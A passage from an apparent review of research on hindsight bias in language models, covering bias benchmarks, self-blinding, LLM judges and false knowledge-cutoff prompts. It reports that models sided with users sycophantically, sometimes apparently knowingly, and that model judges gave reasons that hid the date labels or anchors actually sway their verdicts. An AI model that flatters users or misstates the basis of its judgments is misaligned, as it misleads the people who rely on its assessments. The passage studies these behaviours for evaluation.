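| WizardLM-2 8x22B | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| WizardLM-2 7B | 0.21 | −0.05 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
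| Random answers | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

All 20 models have a positive hindsight score, with an average of about 0.35. The published average is 0.33 because it includes a baseline that answers at random. Hindsight scores vary less across models than scores for several other biases, such as in-group bias (favouring one's own group), which range from 0.00 to 0.85.

Larger models did not reliably show less bias. GPT-4o scored lower than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but Mistral Large scored higher than Mistral Small, and Gemma 2 27B higher than Gemma 2 9B. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, scored lowest, but it failed to choose an option in a third of all its tests. It probably processed the question too poorly for the true value to influence its answers.

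By the published averages, hindsight bias ranks eighth of the 30 at 0.33, about level with loss aversion and the bandwagon effect. Information bias, the wish for more information even when it could not change the decision, ranks first at 0.54. This ranking means little because the tests differ so much that their scores don't measure the same quantity. The information bias score, for example, compares a model's answers to two different questions, one about its confidence in a plan and the other about its desire for more information.

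Malberg and colleagues also rank models by average absolute score, which ignores whether an answer moved in the biased direction or the opposite one. The random baseline scores 0.54 on this measure, and the real models score between 0.32 and 0.41. A model can therefore look more biased overall just by being inconsistent. The hindsight averages keep the sign, so random movements cancel out.

The hindsight test may be a second anchoring test, since both add a number to the prompt and check whether the answer changes. No version of the hindsight test replaced the true value with an irrelevant number. The scores in the table suggest that the two tests don't measure quite the same thing. Gemini 1.5 Flash has the highest hindsight score but one of the lower anchoring scores, Llama 3.1 70B shows the opposite pattern, and the correlation between the two scores across the 20 models is only about 0.3.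 But this is too little evidence to say how much of the hindsight score is anchoring.

### Later batteries mostly leave hindsight out

Hindsight bias was an unusual choice of bias to test in 2024. In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024) listed 38 biases that earlier studies had tested in language models, and neither hindsight bias nor outcome bias was among them.

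The largest later battery, *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025), also leaves out both. It collected more than 2.8 million answers from 45 models on eight biases, including anchoring, framing and confirmation bias. The answers were consistent with the bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. More detail in the prompt reduced most biases, by up to 14.9%, but increased overattribution, the habit of attributing what people do to their character instead of their circumstances, by up to 8.8%. Overattribution is probably the closest of the eight to blaming a decision maker for bad luck. *CogBias* (2026), which covers four families of bias, lists hindsight bias among the important biases it omits.

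In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models questionnaires designed for people. They report that advanced models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek v2.5 resisted regret aversion better than people do, choosing the best option regardless of possible regret or hindsight bias. This remark is about a related bias, so it is weak evidence about hindsight bias.

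The most direct recent evidence comes from Jhang, whose battery covers five kinds of bias and states the outcome as an everyday event, not a number, which makes anchoring a less likely explanation. When the prompt told the models to set the outcome aside, their estimates were slightly lower than when they did not know it. Without that instruction, the estimates were higher by 3.93 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.85 for Gemini 3.8 Flash at high reasoning effort. Both differences are below 5 points, which Jhang had set in advance as the smallest difference of interest. Even with the increase, Gemini's estimates would still be about three points lower than when it did not know the outcome. The tasks and scales differ too much from those behind the 2024 scores to conclude that models have improved, although the bias looks much milder here.

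### One template for a whole bias

A thousand tests per bias is enough for some purposes. Even if a model's scores were spread as widely as possible between −1 and 1, the average of 1,000 independent tests would have a standard error of only about 0.03. If the five cases for each scenario were so similar that they counted as one, the standard error would be about 0.07. The gap between Gemini 1.5 Flash at 0.53 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 0.17 is therefore unlikely to be chance.

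All 1,000 hindsight tests come from the same pair of templates, so they show how a model responds to that pattern in 200 settings. The results may not hold for hindsight tests written differently. Knipper and colleagues wrote 20 to 40 templates for each bias, which is a better basis for general claims.

Measured loss aversion can depend heavily on the template. In Malberg and colleagues' battery, GPT-4o scored 0.62 and Qwen2.5 72B scored 0.69, both among the highest scores, which on their own would suggest strong loss aversion. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) tested both models on coin tosses with a fixed possible win of $6 and a varying possible loss. Given no other information, GPT-4o weighed losses only about 9% more heavily than gains, and Qwen weighed gains slightly more heavily than losses.

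The battery's loss aversion template, as published, also has a flaw. The model chooses between a sure gain, say $100, and a coin toss that either wins a multiple of that amount or loses $100. Taking the sure gain counts as loss aversion. The researchers require a multiple above 2 and state that the toss is then worth more on average. But with a multiple of 2.5, the toss is worth (250 − 100) / 2 = $75, so the sure $100 is the better choice. The toss is worth more only if the multiple is above 3, and generating more cases from the template does not average out this kind of error.

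The answer format also matters. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, the hindsight measure for Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort rose by about 4.5 points, more than five times the effect of removing the instruction to set the outcome aside.

### Do models copy the biases they read about?

Many of these tests adapt famous experiments, which probably appear in the models' training data. Zhou and colleagues warn that a model may recall the right answer to a questionnaire and so look more rational than it is. A model could also look less rational than it is if it imitates the human behavior reported in those experiments.

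Yechiam and Tarabeih tested this second possibility with loss aversion. In one of their four studies, GPT-4o and Qwen read about a fictitious experiment before deciding whether to accept the coin tosses. In some sessions, the participants in that experiment mostly refused to risk $5 to win $6, while in others they mostly accepted even a $6 risk. The researchers then calculated how heavily the model weighed losses compared with gains, where 1 means equal weight.

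GPT-4o averaged about 1.24 after reading about the loss-averse participants and 1.07 after reading about the others. Qwen averaged 1.74 and about 0.93, respectively. Whether the experiment supposedly had 10,583 participants or 43 made no significant difference, although a careful reader would have given the smaller experiment much less weight.

In another study, the models read the abstracts of real scientific papers. GPT-4o weighed losses 1.79 times as heavily as gains after reading an abstract that reported an average of 1.96 in people, and 1.04 times as heavily after one that reported 1.07. It reproduced the loss aversion reported in the first paper even though that paper describes it as a bias. But the prompt included an instruction to answer using only the information provided, and the models may have treated this as an instruction to answer as the participants had. That can't explain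 the results of the study with the fictitious experiment, which had no such instruction.

These results make it plausible that training a model on papers about hindsight bias produces some of that bias, but they don't establish it. Yechiam and Tarabeih put the reports in the prompt, where they probably have far more influence than a few papers among all the training text. They also didn't test for hindsight bias. A model trained on Fischhoff's work might reproduce his students' bias, or it might recognise the test and avoid the bias, and we can't tell which from a battery score.

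### Invented managers and historical decisions

GPT-4o invented the scenarios, so a model answering the control version has no access to the true value. The scores therefore measure only the effect of outcomes stated in the prompt. A model's answers might be unaffected by a sales figure in the prompt and still be influenced by an outcome learned in training, such as how the swine flu programme ended.

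The task is also narrower than judging a decision. The prompt includes the evaluators' opinion, so the model only has to turn a phrase like "fairly good" into a percentage. To judge the officials of 1976, it would have to work out what they knew and how sure they could have been from a large and partly contradictory record, then decide whether vaccinating the whole population was reasonable. Gemini 1.5 Pro has the best hindsight score of any large model in the battery, 0.17, but this doesn't show how well it would judge the officials.

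## Asking a model to disregard a fact, and hiding the fact instead

If a stated outcome changes a model's judgment, a tester can either tell the model to disregard the outcome or leave it out of the prompt. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, compared these two approaches for a person's race and gender, and for which side of a dispute the user was on. They did not test outcomes, but they gave their models the same task as Fischhoff's second group, to answer as if they did not know something, and they had a better way to check the answers.

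### The blind answer as a baseline

Fischhoff had to compare students who knew the ending with other students who didn't. Christian and Mazor could ask the same model the same question with and without the fact. They use the answer without it, the blind answer, as a baseline. In each case, the difference between the baseline and the answer given with the fact shows how much the fact changed the model's answer.

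Christian and Mazor used 65 scenarios that each require a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or award a scholarship, with "yes" always favouring the person. Each scenario had a version for every combination of two genders and four races, which makes 65 × 2 × 4 = 520 prompts. Another 65 prompts left out race and gender and referred to the person as "they". The scenarios came from an older dataset written by a language model, in which versions of the same scenario differed in more than race and gender. For example, 60-year-old military recruits were described as "young", "old" or "elderly" depending on their race and gender. Christian and Mazor therefore rewrote each scenario as a fixed template.

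They measured the answers in logits. The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Each answer is measured as the logit of the probability that the model says "yes" when choosing between "yes" and "no". A probability of 50% has a logit of 0, 73% has a logit of about 1, and 95% has a logit of about 3. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the answers with race and gender were 3.85 logits away from the blind answers on average. A shift of that size multiplies or divides the odds by about 47, enough to move a probability from 50% to 98%. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, the average distance was 1.34 logits.

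### Instructions that moved the answers further away

Christian and Mazor then tried several ways of asking the models to disregard race and gender. The table gives the average distance from the blind answer, in logits.

| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Do not discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Decide as if you didn't know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |
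| Consider only a redacted version, in the same conversation | 7.25 | 3.81 |

Every instruction increased the distance from the blind answers, which the model gave without knowing race or gender, and the request to simulate ignorance increased it most. The instructions also partly reduced the differences between groups. Both effects can occur if an instruction makes a model more willing to say "yes" to everybody, because it then treats the groups more equally while moving further from its blind answers. The request to simulate ignorance did make "yes" more likely, especially in scenarios where the blind answer was "no".

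In some cases the bias reversed. GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67 logits in the scholarship scenario, but disfavoured them by 1.95 logits when Christian and Mazor asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's race and gender.

For the last row of the table, the conversation contained the original scenario followed by a version without race and gender, and the model was told to imagine that it had never seen the original. GPT-4.1's answers still differed from the blind ones by 7.25 logits, even though it was asked to judge the blind text. Writing a clean version of a case therefore helps little if the original is still in the conversation.

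These distances overstate how many decisions changed. A move from 99% to 99.99% is about 4.6 logits, but the answer is "yes" both times. Some of the distance may also come from the wording of the instructions, because the blind prompts did not include those instructions. Adding "decide as if you didn't know" to a scenario that never mentioned race or gender would show how much the phrase changes the answer. Both models are old and had to answer in one word without reasoning first, so a current model that reasons before it answers might do better.

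### Consulting a copy that hasn't seen the fact

Christian and Mazor's remedy, self-blinding, gives the model a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of itself in a new session. The model writes a version of the case without the fact it should disregard, so the copy answers without having seen that fact. The model reads the reply and then gives its own answer, which may differ from the copy's.

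The models often did not use the tool. GPT-4.1 used it in 24% of cases when told to ignore race and gender, and in 35% when asked what it would have decided without knowing them. Qwen used it in 30% and 8% of cases, respectively. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender in the prompts it wrote, but it left a gendered pronoun in 33% of them under the first instruction and 18% under the second.

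Christian and Mazor supplied properly redacted prompts themselves to test whether the models would accept a blind answer. In the race and gender scenarios, both models "overwhelmingly" deferred to the copy's blind answer, though the study gives no percentage. Their answers were closer to the blind ones than they had been without any instruction, and no group had a significant advantage or disadvantage.

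The study does give percentages for its test of sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. The test used 60 disputes, such as two flatmates arguing about washing up. Each prompt contained both accounts, and only the labels showed which was the user's. GPT-4.1's support for a position was 9.34 logits higher when it was the user's. Telling the model not to be sycophantic overcorrected, producing a bias of 5.94 logits against the user. The blind copy received the same accounts labelled with random letters. GPT-4.1 deferred to the copy's verdict in 79% of cases, and Qwen did so in 85%.

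GPT-4.1 deferred more often when the copy had sided with the user (83%) than when it had not (76%). Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. But a model that combined the copy's verdict with its own initial leaning towards the user would produce the same pattern, whether or not it recognised that leaning as a bias.

### What carries over to outcomes

The method applies directly when the outcome is only in the prompt. Suppose a hospital asks a model to review the surgeon's decision to operate at an 8% risk, and the file records that the patient died. The model can send a copy of itself the file without the death, and the copy's rating shows how the model would have rated the decision without knowing the outcome. As before, that rating is the right standard only if the file includes everything relevant that the surgeon knew.

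An outcome is probably harder to redact than a person's race or gender. A mention of the patient's widow or an inquest reveals the death as surely as "she" reveals gender, and the facts someone chose to include in a file written afterwards can hint at it too. Someone other than the model should check the redacted version, given how often GPT-4.1 missed a pronoun.

It is unclear whether an instruction to disregard an outcome would backfire as badly. Developers train models not to discriminate, so a prompt that mentions race may trigger unusually lenient answers. Developers probably train models much less on how to treat the outcomes of decisions, so the effect could be smaller for outcomes or go the other way.

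Self-blinding can't remove an outcome stored in the weights, because the fresh copy has the same weights. A model could delete every mention of what happened after 1976 from an account of the swine flu programme, but its copy would still have learned in training that the pandemic never came. If the model then deferred to the copy, its verdict would look blind but contain the same hindsight. A model whose training data ended before the event could replace the copy, but it would usually be a much weaker judge, like GPT-2 small in the healthcare study.

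### Setting an outcome aside, and making five estimates

Jhang did test outcomes in one of five experiments, the one on everyday events described earlier. Jhang also tried asking for five estimates in one answer, each with a weight, and averaging them. The idea comes from research on people, which found that the average of a person's guesses can be more accurate than a single guess. In a published example from another of the experiments, GPT-6.1 Sol gave estimates of 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5% with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The weighted average is 1.925%, while its single estimate for the same question was 2%.

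The table shows how many percentage points the models' estimates moved from those they made without knowing the outcome. The first and last columns are the middle column plus Jhang's published differences.

| Model | Outcome stated, no instruction | Told to set it aside, one estimate | Told to set it aside, five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +46.0 | −2.3 | −2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.8 | −3.2 | −1.4 |
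| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | +9.0 | −1.9 | −0.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | −3.1 | −4.0 | +0.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +49.6 | 0.0 | +6.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | +46.4 | −7.8 | −2.0 |

Three models raised their estimates by more than 45 points when they were not told to disregard the outcome. Jhang reports these increases as descriptive, outside the study's formal tests. They may not be hindsight bias in the usual sense, because a model that took the question to be whether the event had happened would answer close to 100%, which would raise the average by about this much. Current models also seem to differ, with almost no hindsight bias in Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini but more in GPT-6.1 Sol.

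The instruction removed nearly all of the increase. This seems to contradict Christian and Mazor's results because the two studies measure different things. Jhang averages the signed shifts, so upward and downward errors cancel. If one estimate rises by 20 points and another falls by 24, the average shift is −2, although the average distance from the blind answer is 22. Jhang's figures therefore show that the instruction left little average shift towards the stated outcome, but not that the models reproduced their blind answers in each case.

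Asking for five estimates brought four of the six rows closer to zero and made gpt-oss-120b clearly worse. Even the improvements may not come from better reconstruction of the blind answer, because the format can also change how firmly a model accepts a stated fact, apart from any effect on hindsight. In another condition, the prompt stated that an event had occurred and then simply asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100%. Asking for five estimates instead of one moved gpt-oss-120b's answers 10.7 points further from 100% and Claude Sonnet 5.5's 4.2 points closer.

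Asking for several weighted estimates also doesn't reliably improve accuracy. On probability problems with a known solution, the average error across four models was about 5 points for a single estimate and 10.5 for several weighted ones. It was under 1 point when the prompt asked for step-by-step arithmetic.

### Scores and dates that influence a model judge

Companies and researchers often use language models as judges that grade other models' answers, which has led to research on facts that a judge ought to disregard. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade 20 texts on a scale of 0 to 5. Some prompts included a note that the text was a revision, with an attempt number and a random previous score below the pass mark of 4.

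Seven of the eight models gave lower grades when the note was present. Average grades fell by 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, and Claude passed the texts 22 percentage points less often. Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested a warning to disregard the note with one model on one task. The warning did not reduce the effect, though it did improve accuracy in a separate experiment on human-labelled company data. The result resembles that of Wang and Redelmeier's general warning about bias, although Kapetanovic and colleagues' warning named the information to disregard.

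Some of the drop may have been reasonable, because the judges did not know the scores were random. A real low score from an earlier reviewer is some evidence that a text is weak, just as a death is some evidence of a bad decision when the risk is unknown.

LLM judges don't follow every misleading cue. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites research in which judges often ignored a wrong reference answer, and concludes that a cue's influence depends on the task and the cue's form. An instruction to disregard information may therefore work for one kind of information and fail for another, so a tester who wants a model to disregard outcomes has to test the instruction on outcomes specifically.

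A model's explanation of its judgment is a poor guide to whether a cue influenced it. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the better of two answers to a question and briefly explain why. They labelled one answer as written in 2025 and the other as written in 1950. Across 100 pairs, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when that answer was labelled 2025, and 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. Both models gave reasons such as clarity and completeness, and neither ever mentioned the labels.

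*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of six models, found two exceptions. On factual questions, Gemma 3 27B mentioned the dates in 46% of its reasons and Qwen3 235B in 57%. Swapping the labels still changed how often they chose the first answer, by 37 and 32 percentage points, so mentioning a cue did not stop it from influencing the verdict. On pairs of short stories, Gemma never mentioned the dates and Qwen did so in only 5% of its reasons, but the labels influenced their choices almost as much.

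The required format put the choice before the reason, so these reasons are justifications of a verdict the models had already given, not reasoning traces. The earlier study's prompt for factual questions also included an instruction to consider correctness and clarity, which steers the explanation towards the content. A model that reasons before it chooses might mention the date more often.

When the outcome is in the prompt, a tester can compare the model's rating with one made without the outcome to see whether it changed the rating, so the model's explanation isn't needed. That comparison isn't available if the model learned the outcome in training. The tester may then have to rely on the model's own text, even though its reasoning can show no sign of the outcome when that knowledge has affected the rating.

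## Telling a model that its memory ends in a given year

A tester who can't delete an outcome from a model's weights can still tell the model to answer as if it had never learned that outcome. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested an instruction that gives the model a false cutoff date well before its training data end.

If the false cutoff is 2018, the model is told that its memory ends on December 31, 2017 and that it has no access to anything later. It is also told to assume it never learned of later events, "even if they seem obvious or intuitive to you now", and to reply with only its answer. A second version allows silent reasoning but forbids reasoning about anything from the cutoff year onwards.

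Gao and colleagues used three sets of questions. The factual set has 675 yes-or-no questions about facts that have changed since 1960, such as whether people in India can use TikTok. The semantic set has 303 words that are new or have changed meaning. With a cutoff around 2010, for instance, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock. In both sets, the questions are directly about what the model is supposed to have forgotten.

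The counterfactual set has 689 questions whose answers depend on a later event that the question doesn't name. Gao and colleagues collected more than 200 articles on events since 2000 and had GPT-4o pick out events that disrupted other events. GPT-4o then wrote questions whose correct answer changes depending on whether the disruption happened, and the researchers reviewed them by hand.

### The year of the Tokyo Olympics

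One of these questions is in which year Tokyo held the Olympics. Without a false cutoff, the correct answer is 2021, because the Covid-19 pandemic forced the organisers to postpone the Games. With a cutoff of 2018, the model should answer 2020, because Tokyo was due to host the Games that year, the Summer Olympics take place every four years, and the pandemic had not yet happened.

If a model told that its memory ends in 2017 says the Tokyo Olympics will be held in 2021, later knowledge has leaked, because nobody in 2017 had reason to expect the Games that year. The answer doesn't mention the pandemic, so a model could give it while seeming to obey the ban on later events. To answer 2020, the model has to avoid mentioning the pandemic and also disregard the postponement it caused.

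Gao and colleagues count a factual or counterfactual question as a success if the false cutoff changes the model's answer. For the semantic set, they use another model to measure how similar the definition is to the word's old and new meanings, then calculate

share = similarity to old meaning / (similarity to old meaning + similarity to new meaning)

Any increase in this share counts as a success. If the similarities are 0.30 and 0.70 without the cutoff and 0.33 and 0.67 with it, the share rises from 0.30 to 0.33, which is a success even though the model's definition is still mostly the modern one. A model that was unaffected by the cutoff and only reworded its definition might succeed about half the time, so semantic scores can overstate the cutoff's effect.

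### Results for each set

DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o succeeded, on average, on about 82.5% of factual questions, 70.0% of semantic ones and 19.2% of counterfactual ones. Gao and colleagues also tested two reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. The table gives the success rates with the first and second versions of the instruction.

| Model | Factual | Semantic | Counterfactual |
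|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 84.1% / 84.6% | 66.7% / 66.7% | 72.3% / 70.1% |
| OpenAI o3 (reasoning) | 89.9% / 88.7% | 56.8% / 61.7% | 47.8% / 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.6% / 76.4% | 57.8% / 57.1% | 15.2% / 12.5% |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% / 86.5% | 74.6% / 69.3% | 14.4% / 20.1% |

The two DeepSeek models are the most useful to compare because the company trained both from the same base model. They differed little on factual questions, but R1 succeeded about five times as often on counterfactual ones. A model that reasons first can work out that the pandemic moved the Games, that nobody in 2017 knew this, and that the answer should be 2020. The 19% average is therefore weak evidence of how reasoning models, now the norm, would do.

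Every question in the factual set has an answer that should change, so a model that simply switched its answer whenever it read a false cutoff would score 100%. To catch this, the set would need some questions whose answers stay the same.

### Recalling the cutoff before answering

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tried to improve the first version of the instruction by having the model write a sentence or two before answering. In Self-Recall, the model restates its cutoff, for example by writing that it knows only what was public up to the end of 2004. In Question-Recall, it briefly summarizes facts relevant to the question, with their years. They compared these methods with answering directly and with two common prompting techniques, reasoning step by step and making a plan and then following it.

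They scored the counterfactual questions more strictly than Gao and colleagues had. The model had to choose the correct answer for the cutoff year from four options, and switching to another wrong answer no longer counted. The table gives the share of these questions each model got right.

| What the model writes before its answer | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.0% | 50.5% | 61.6% |
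| Step-by-step reasoning | 32.6% | 25.1% | 61.2% |
| A plan and its steps | 36.4% | 31.7% | 56.4% |
| Its cutoff | 53.2% | 64.6% | 68.4% |
| Relevant facts with years | 43.6% | 55.1% | 68.9% |
| Its cutoff, then relevant facts | 58.6% | 66.4% | 70.2% |
| Relevant facts, then its cutoff | 50.2% | 59.7% | 71.2% |

Restating the cutoff and then recalling facts raised the scores by 9 to 20 percentage points over answering directly, but the models still got 30% to 41% of the questions wrong. The combination hardly helped with word meanings, raising scores by 0.3 to 4.3 points. In one example, the model stated that its knowledge ended before 2003 and then gave the modern definition of "flash mob", including the use of social media to organise one.

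Step-by-step reasoning halved GPT-4o's score, although reasoning models had done best in the earlier study. Asai and colleagues suggest that writing out the steps leads a model to retrieve later events. In their example, the question is when YouTube launched its Partner Program, the cutoff is 2005, and the expected answer is "never launched". Reasoning step by step, the model wrote that YouTube was founded in 2005 and launched the programme in 2007, then chose 2007. Reasoning models may retrieve the same facts but be better at excluding them from their answers.

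GPT-4o's results without any recall also differ between the two studies. With the same instruction and the lenient scoring, it succeeded on 14.4% of counterfactual questions in the first study and 56.7% in the second. Asai and colleagues kept only questions that all their models answered correctly without a cutoff, whereas Gao and colleagues required a correct answer from just one of three models. If GPT-4o hadn't learned about the later event, the cutoff had nothing to change, and the question counted as a failure. But this can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o's factual score fell from 85.5% in the first study to 64.7% in the second. The absolute scores depend so much on which questions were selected that only comparisons within each study mean much.

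Asai and colleagues also wrote a test with 900 wars, battles and other events, 100 from each century since the 13th. They asked Llama 3.3 70B whether each event had ever occurred, with cutoffs ranging from nine years before the event to the year it happened. The combined recall method raised the average success rate from 72.0% to 89.5%. However, the correct answer was always "no", so part of the gain may have come from the model becoming more likely to answer "no" in general.

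### Correct answers that depend on later knowledge

A model can answer a question correctly and still use information it was told to forget. One model, reasoning step by step with a cutoff of 2021, was asked whether El Salvador had adopted Bitcoin as legal tender. It wrote that the country's legislature had passed the law on June 9, 2021, then added that it had no information about events after 2020 and answered "no", which counts as a success.

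The recall methods can produce the same thing less obviously. For the YouTube question, one version led the model to write that YouTube had not introduced a Partner Program as of 2004. YouTube did not exist in 2004, so a model with no information from after that year could not have written the sentence.

In at least one case, the expected answer requires knowledge from after the cutoff. The question asks which country hosted the 2015 Africa Cup of Nations, with a cutoff of 2010. Equatorial Guinea hosted it after Morocco asked for a postponement over Ebola fears and lost the right to host. The expected answer is Morocco. But African football's governing body did not choose Morocco until January 2011, more than a year after the model's supposed memory ends, so someone with that memory could only have guessed.

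This is one example, and most of the questions may be sound. But GPT-4o, which wrote the expected answers for the counterfactual set, had information about how events turned out that the people who supplied Fischhoff's baseline lacked.

### Four tasks in ExAnte

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ExAnte*, measured leakage in four tasks:

- predicting the share price of a large technology company one year ahead (1,757 questions)
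- giving the exact date of an unexpected event that has yet to happen (304 questions)
- writing facts about a topic, using only what was known by a given year (630 topics)
- listing notable computer science papers published before a given date (98 fields)

For the share prices and event dates, they first asked each model for the answer without a cutoff and excluded questions it got wrong, since a model can't leak what it doesn't know. An event date counts as leaked if it is exactly right. A share price counts as leaked if

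|predicted price − actual later price| / price at the cutoff < 0.03

When asked, as of December 30, 2021, what Apple's share price would be a year later, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered $129.93, which was correct to the cent.

For lists of facts or papers, Liu and colleagues checked each item against old and current versions of Wikipedia or the paper's earliest publication date. They tested a basic prompt, such as "Assume today is 2012-01-28", and then added an explicit instruction not to use later information. The table shows how leakage changed with the added instruction.

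| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 86.6% → 7.2% | 86.6% → 43.9% | 36.2% → 5.9% |
| Event dates, one week ahead | 67.3% → 38.0% | 60.3% → 26.7% | 97.4% → 97.7% |
| Event dates, one year ahead | 12.1% → 3.5% | 27.9% → 1.9% | 86.1% → 71.7% |
| Wikipedia facts | 12.5% → 10.2% | 19.8% → 20.8% | 13.8% → 14.0% |
| Lists of papers | 82.0% → 86.1% | 66.2% → 80.5% | 78.4% → 77.3% |

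The instruction worked well for share prices in two of the three models and hardly at all for Wikipedia facts or papers. The leakage rates for papers exaggerate the problem because a single late paper makes the whole list count as leaked. About 34% of the individual papers GPT-4o listed under the instruction were published after the cutoff year. If each paper in a list of five independently had that chance of being late, about 87% of lists would contain at least one late paper.

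The wording of the event questions may inflate the leakage they measure. One question gave the current date as January 11, 2012, and asked for the exact date on which the Costa Concordia "ran aground off Italy, causing 32 deaths". The ship ran aground two days later, so the question describes a future event as past. A model may resolve this contradiction by giving the date the user seems to want.

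Liu and colleagues also asked the models to check their own answers for leakage and revise them. This was often the most effective method, but GPT-4o often missed leakage in its lists of papers. It reported leakage in 44 of 294 checks, although about 80% of the lists contained some. Revision could also make the leakage worse. One model, given a cutoff at the end of 2011, mentioned Facebook's 2012 stock market flotation, then replaced that claim with one that included how much money the flotation had raised.

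Using a fresh copy of the model, without the earlier conversation, sometimes reduced leakage. For share prices, Claude's leakage after checking fell from 21.3% to 0.1%, which fits Christian and Mazor's finding that a fact is hard to disregard while it remains in the conversation. But GPT-4o's leakage rose from 1.5% to 19.7%, so using a fresh copy is not reliable.

### Newer models and the wording of the date

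These ExAnte results all come from models released in 2024. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* ran the event and Wikipedia tasks on models from 2026, and then trained models to respect a cutoff date.

| Time from the cutoff to the event | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 49.6% | 48.0% | 44.0% |
| 14 days | 13.1% | 11.5% | 41.8% |
| 30 days | 7.2% | 5.2% | 40.5% |

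GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 mostly did not give the date of an event a month away, but they gave it about half the time when the event was a day away. Their leakage rates for Wikipedia facts were between 13% and 17%, similar to those of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Models leaked less when told to use only information from before a date than when told to assume that it was that date. They also leaked less when the instruction came before the question rather than after it. None of these changes moves the date, so they should not affect a model that could really limit itself to what was known by then.

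### Withholding a fact and undoing its influence

Gao and colleagues also ask a question that is closer to judging a past decision. As of 2013, how often would airlines have to track their aircraft over oceans in 2020? The expected answer is that no interval would be required. Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared in 2014, and regulators later required a position report every 15 minutes.

Suppose a model is asked to judge whether an airline's decision in 2013 not to pay for more frequent tracking was reasonable. The model may answer the question about the rule correctly and leave MH370 out of its verdict. It may still rate the risk of losing an aircraft over the ocean as more serious than people did in 2013, because much of what it learned about ocean tracking comes from articles written after the disappearance. It would then judge the airline too harshly without mentioning any later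 facts.

None of these tests would detect that, because they look for a later fact in the answer, or for an answer that only the later fact could explain. ExAnte's share price task comes closest to measuring a judgment, but even it misses partial influence. Apple's shares cost about $178 at the end of 2021. A model that predicted $145 would be about 8% off by ExAnte's formula, so it would not count as leaking, even if it predicted a fall only because its training data recorded one. Probability forecasts can reveal this kind of influence. In such forecasts, *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found that a cutoff instruction closed only about half of the gap between simulated and true ignorance.

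Failing these tests is more informative than passing them. If a model is told that its memory ends in 2017 and still puts the Tokyo Games in 2021, it can't be relied on to judge the organisers' plans as they stood in 2017. An answer of 2020 shows only that the model can remove the effect of one well-known event on one date.

The reasoning models find the later event and work out what would have happened without it. This method is harder to apply to the airline. The model can easily identify the loss of MH370 as the later event, but it has no record of how dangerous it would have rated ocean flights if the aircraft had landed safely.

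## Forecasting questions whose answers the model was told to forget

If later knowledge moves a probability forecast even slightly towards the real outcome, the forecast's Brier score improves. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues used probability forecasts to measure how much later knowledge still affects a model's answers when it is given a false cutoff date.

They gave nine models yes-or-no questions from tournaments on Metaculus, a website where people submit probabilities for future events. The number of questions is 477 in the abstract and 470 in the methods section, but the sample sizes listed for most models support 477. Of these, 201 resolved before April 2024, the models' earliest stated training cutoff, so every model had probably seen the answers in training. The other 276 resolved after January 2025, the latest stated cutoff, so no model should have seen them.

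Each model answered the questions under four conditions. The prompt either did or did not tell it to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023, and the model either answered directly or reasoned step by step first. Li and colleagues ran every question three times per condition and averaged the forecasts. When the prompt sets this false cutoff, the earlier questions test simulated ignorance and the later ones test true ignorance. They argue that a model that could forget on request would forecast both sets equally well.

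### How much of the gap the instruction closed

Li and colleagues measure the failure as a difference between two average Brier scores, both from prompts with the false cutoff:

gap = average score on later questions − average score on earlier questions

Suppose a model scores 0.24 on the later questions and 0.17 on the earlier ones. The gap is 0.24 − 0.17 = 0.07, and since lower scores are better, the model did better on the questions it was supposed to know nothing about. Suppose also that it scored 0.11 on the earlier questions when it was free to use everything it knew. The instruction then closed this share of the original gap:

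(0.17 − 0.11) / (0.24 − 0.11) = 0.06 / 0.13 ≈ 46%

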